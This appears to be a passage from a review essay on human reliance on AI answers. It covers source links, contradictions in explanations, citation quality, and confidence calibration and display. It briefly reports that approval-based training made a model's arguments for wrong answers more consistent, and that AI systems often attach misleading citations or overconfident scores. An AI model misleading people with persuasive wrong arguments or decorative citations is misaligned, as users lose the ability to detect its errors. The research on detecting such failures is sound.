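When people opened a source link, they accepted 82% of the right answers and 63% of the wrong ones. When they didn't, they accepted 75% and 76%. Checking may not explain this difference, because people chose for themselves whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious. Even after opening a link, people accepted most of the wrong answers, although the researchers had found the pages to be real, relevant and generally accurate. A reader still has to find the relevant passage in a whole web page, which is much harder than checking a highlighted sentence.

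When the AI was wrong, sources also raised participants' confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although participants accepted fewer of the AI's answers. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had gone against the AI because it gave no sources. In this experiment, missing sources were no reason to doubt an answer, because right answers lacked them as often as wrong ones.

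### Contradictions that readers can see

Kim and colleagues found that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. For example, the response to the question about Brazil included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but it also listed Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million.

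People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions could have caused the difference. People usually accepted the wrong answer even when its explanation contained a contradiction. Park and colleagues found that 69% of people reported a contradiction when asked to look for errors, which suggests that many of Theta's users weren't looking for them.

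In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people most often caught mistakes by noticing contradictions. When people who saw only an explanation correctly rejected GPT-3.5's verdict, 41% of their comments mentioned a contradiction. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called it false, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York.

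Inconsistencies like these may become rarer. Kim and colleagues got their wrong explanations by asking GPT-4o to defend false answers, and the model could often draw on the true figures and so contradict itself. A model that gets a fact wrong without being told to can repeat the error consistently. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made a model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

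Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions. That might help, but software that can find a contradiction could often use it to correct the answer before showing it, as with the maze path that turned blue after crossing a wall. Highlighting would be most useful when the software can detect a conflict between two statements but can't determine which is right.

### Whether citations inform people or only reassure them

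The links in the Theta experiment were good. To learn whether people notice bad links, researchers have to vary link quality.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw citations to pages the system had found for someone else's question.

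Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and one worked as well as five. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, so people seem to have had some sense of which citations were relevant, perhaps from the web addresses. The researchers conclude that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The gain over no citations was only 0.13 points, which could be due to chance with about 1,000 ratings in each group.

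Participants rarely checked the citations, though. They had to move the mouse over a citation to see its address, and did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. They trusted the answers they checked less than the others. They may have lost trust because of what they saw, or checked because they were already doubtful.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that links can raise trust even when they are bad. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, including gun control and vaccines. Adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Broken, invalid or made-up links raised it about as much as valid ones (the difference was 0.02 points). People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers.

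An effect of 0.09 points is small, and trust isn't the same as acceptance. The experiment also couldn't show whether links helped people spot wrong answers, because it varied the quality of the links but kept the text the same. But it showed that, on average, people didn't rate an answer lower when its references were useless.

*Search Arena* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside the laboratory. On its website, users compared answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the better one. In about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, and the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) as for supporting ones (0.29). These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that users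 liked. Users may also reasonably prefer an answer for its content without caring whether each citation supports its claim.

Misleading citations are too common for users to ignore. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examined citations in ten models' answers to real users' questions and found that up to 90% of users saw at least one misleading citation. It scored whether each source suited the question and whether the answer reported the source accurately, and found a trade-off between the two. A user who opens a link and finds the quoted statement there may therefore still be relying on an unsuitable source.

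People's own accounts suggest they check more than these experiments show. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Nearly 95% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time but not always, and looking at the sources provided was one of the most common ways. The survey and the experiments can both be right, because someone who checks one answer in ten does verify "some of the time". People probably also check more when the answer matters to them than when they are paid to answer trivia questions.

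One remedy is to put the relevant evidence in the answer so that readers don't have to open the source. In interviews with Warren and colleagues, people said they preferred short excerpts attached to particular claims. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a similar approach for questions about research papers, in which a tool splits each answer into claims and links each claim to evidence. People trusted the AI less with this tool than with ordinary citations, but their behaviour didn't change. They also found the display cluttered.

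Sources can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as the Theta experiment shows, but only if the sources are good and some people read them. Otherwise, a link is mostly a sign that evidence exists. A system can attach links to wrong answers as well as right ones, so a link can be about equally likely to appear with either (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

### Calibration and confident mistakes

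Confidence scores ask less of the reader, who has no page to open. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Of all the answers to which the AI gives a confidence of 60%, for example, 60% should be right. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions with two options each and uses only two scores:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 40 |
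| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |

This AI is perfectly calibrated and gets 880 answers right, 760 of the 800 confident ones and 120 of the 200 uncertain ones. A person who would get 75% of the uncertain questions right alone can accept the confident answers and decide the rest without the AI. That gives 760 + 150 = 910 correct decisions. Most of the uncertain answers are right, so a low score doesn't show that an answer is wrong, but it does identify the questions on which this person is more accurate than the AI.

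The person still accepts 40 wrong answers. These have the same 95% score as the 760 right ones, so the person can't use the score to tell them apart. Better calibration wouldn't help, because 95% of these 800 answers are in fact right. If the AI gave all 1,000 answers a confidence of 88%, which is its overall accuracy, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be no use for finding mistakes.

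Confidence scores can also be wrong. If an AI reports 95% for answers that are right only 70% of the time, people who believe the score will defer to the AI too often. A score can come from the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers, or from asking the model how sure it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested the second method, using a scale from 0 to 100, and found that the scores depended more on how committed a model was to its answer than on whether the answer was correct. A model that has settled on a wrong answer may therefore report high confidence in it. The probabilities that Cohen and colleagues showed students on law-school questions had the same weakness.

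### What people do with displayed confidence

Even a good confidence score helps only if people understand it and act on it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, who all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed about what the score meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

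The researchers then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a drug. Some versions expressed the chatbot's confidence as high or low, as 85% or 30%, or through the answer's wording. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones 3.62, so they noticed the difference but made little use of it. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment shows how strongly people respond to confidence but not whether a calibrated score would help them.

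Warren and colleagues found that people lost much more trust in the chatbot after learning that an answer was wrong than they gained after learning that one was right. Confident mistakes reduced trust especially sharply. This could make people less willing to believe later confidence scores, but the study couldn't test that because each participant saw only one answer.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similarly small response. People rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was fairly certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. Explaining the uncertainty made no measurable difference to these ratings.

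Another approach is to mark the uncertain parts of an answer, which could show people what to check. In Li and Aral's experiment, some participants saw uncertain passages in orange, sometimes with confident passages in green. Marking lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and trust was about a third of a point lower with orange alone than with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, these figures imply that orange alone lowered trust and both colours together left it roughly unchanged, although Li and Aral conclude that both versions reduced it.

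People who trust an AI less don't necessarily judge its answers better. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers. Palod and colleagues describe two similar results. Bo and colleagues found that several methods of changing how people rely on language models reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because when a right answer and a wrong answer had the same score, people couldn't tell them apart.

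In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's answer and confidence score outperformed both the AI and people working alone. This is encouraging for confidence scores, but no group saw the answers without them, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed.

The effect of marking uncertainty also depends on how much text each mark covers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on single words or word fragments, marks on the relations that an answer states, and a score for the whole answer. The word-level marks made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Marks on relations and whole-answer scores both made people less confident in their own decisions. People who saw marks on relations also opened fewer links, searched the web less, and said they relied more on the AI and its uncertainty information.
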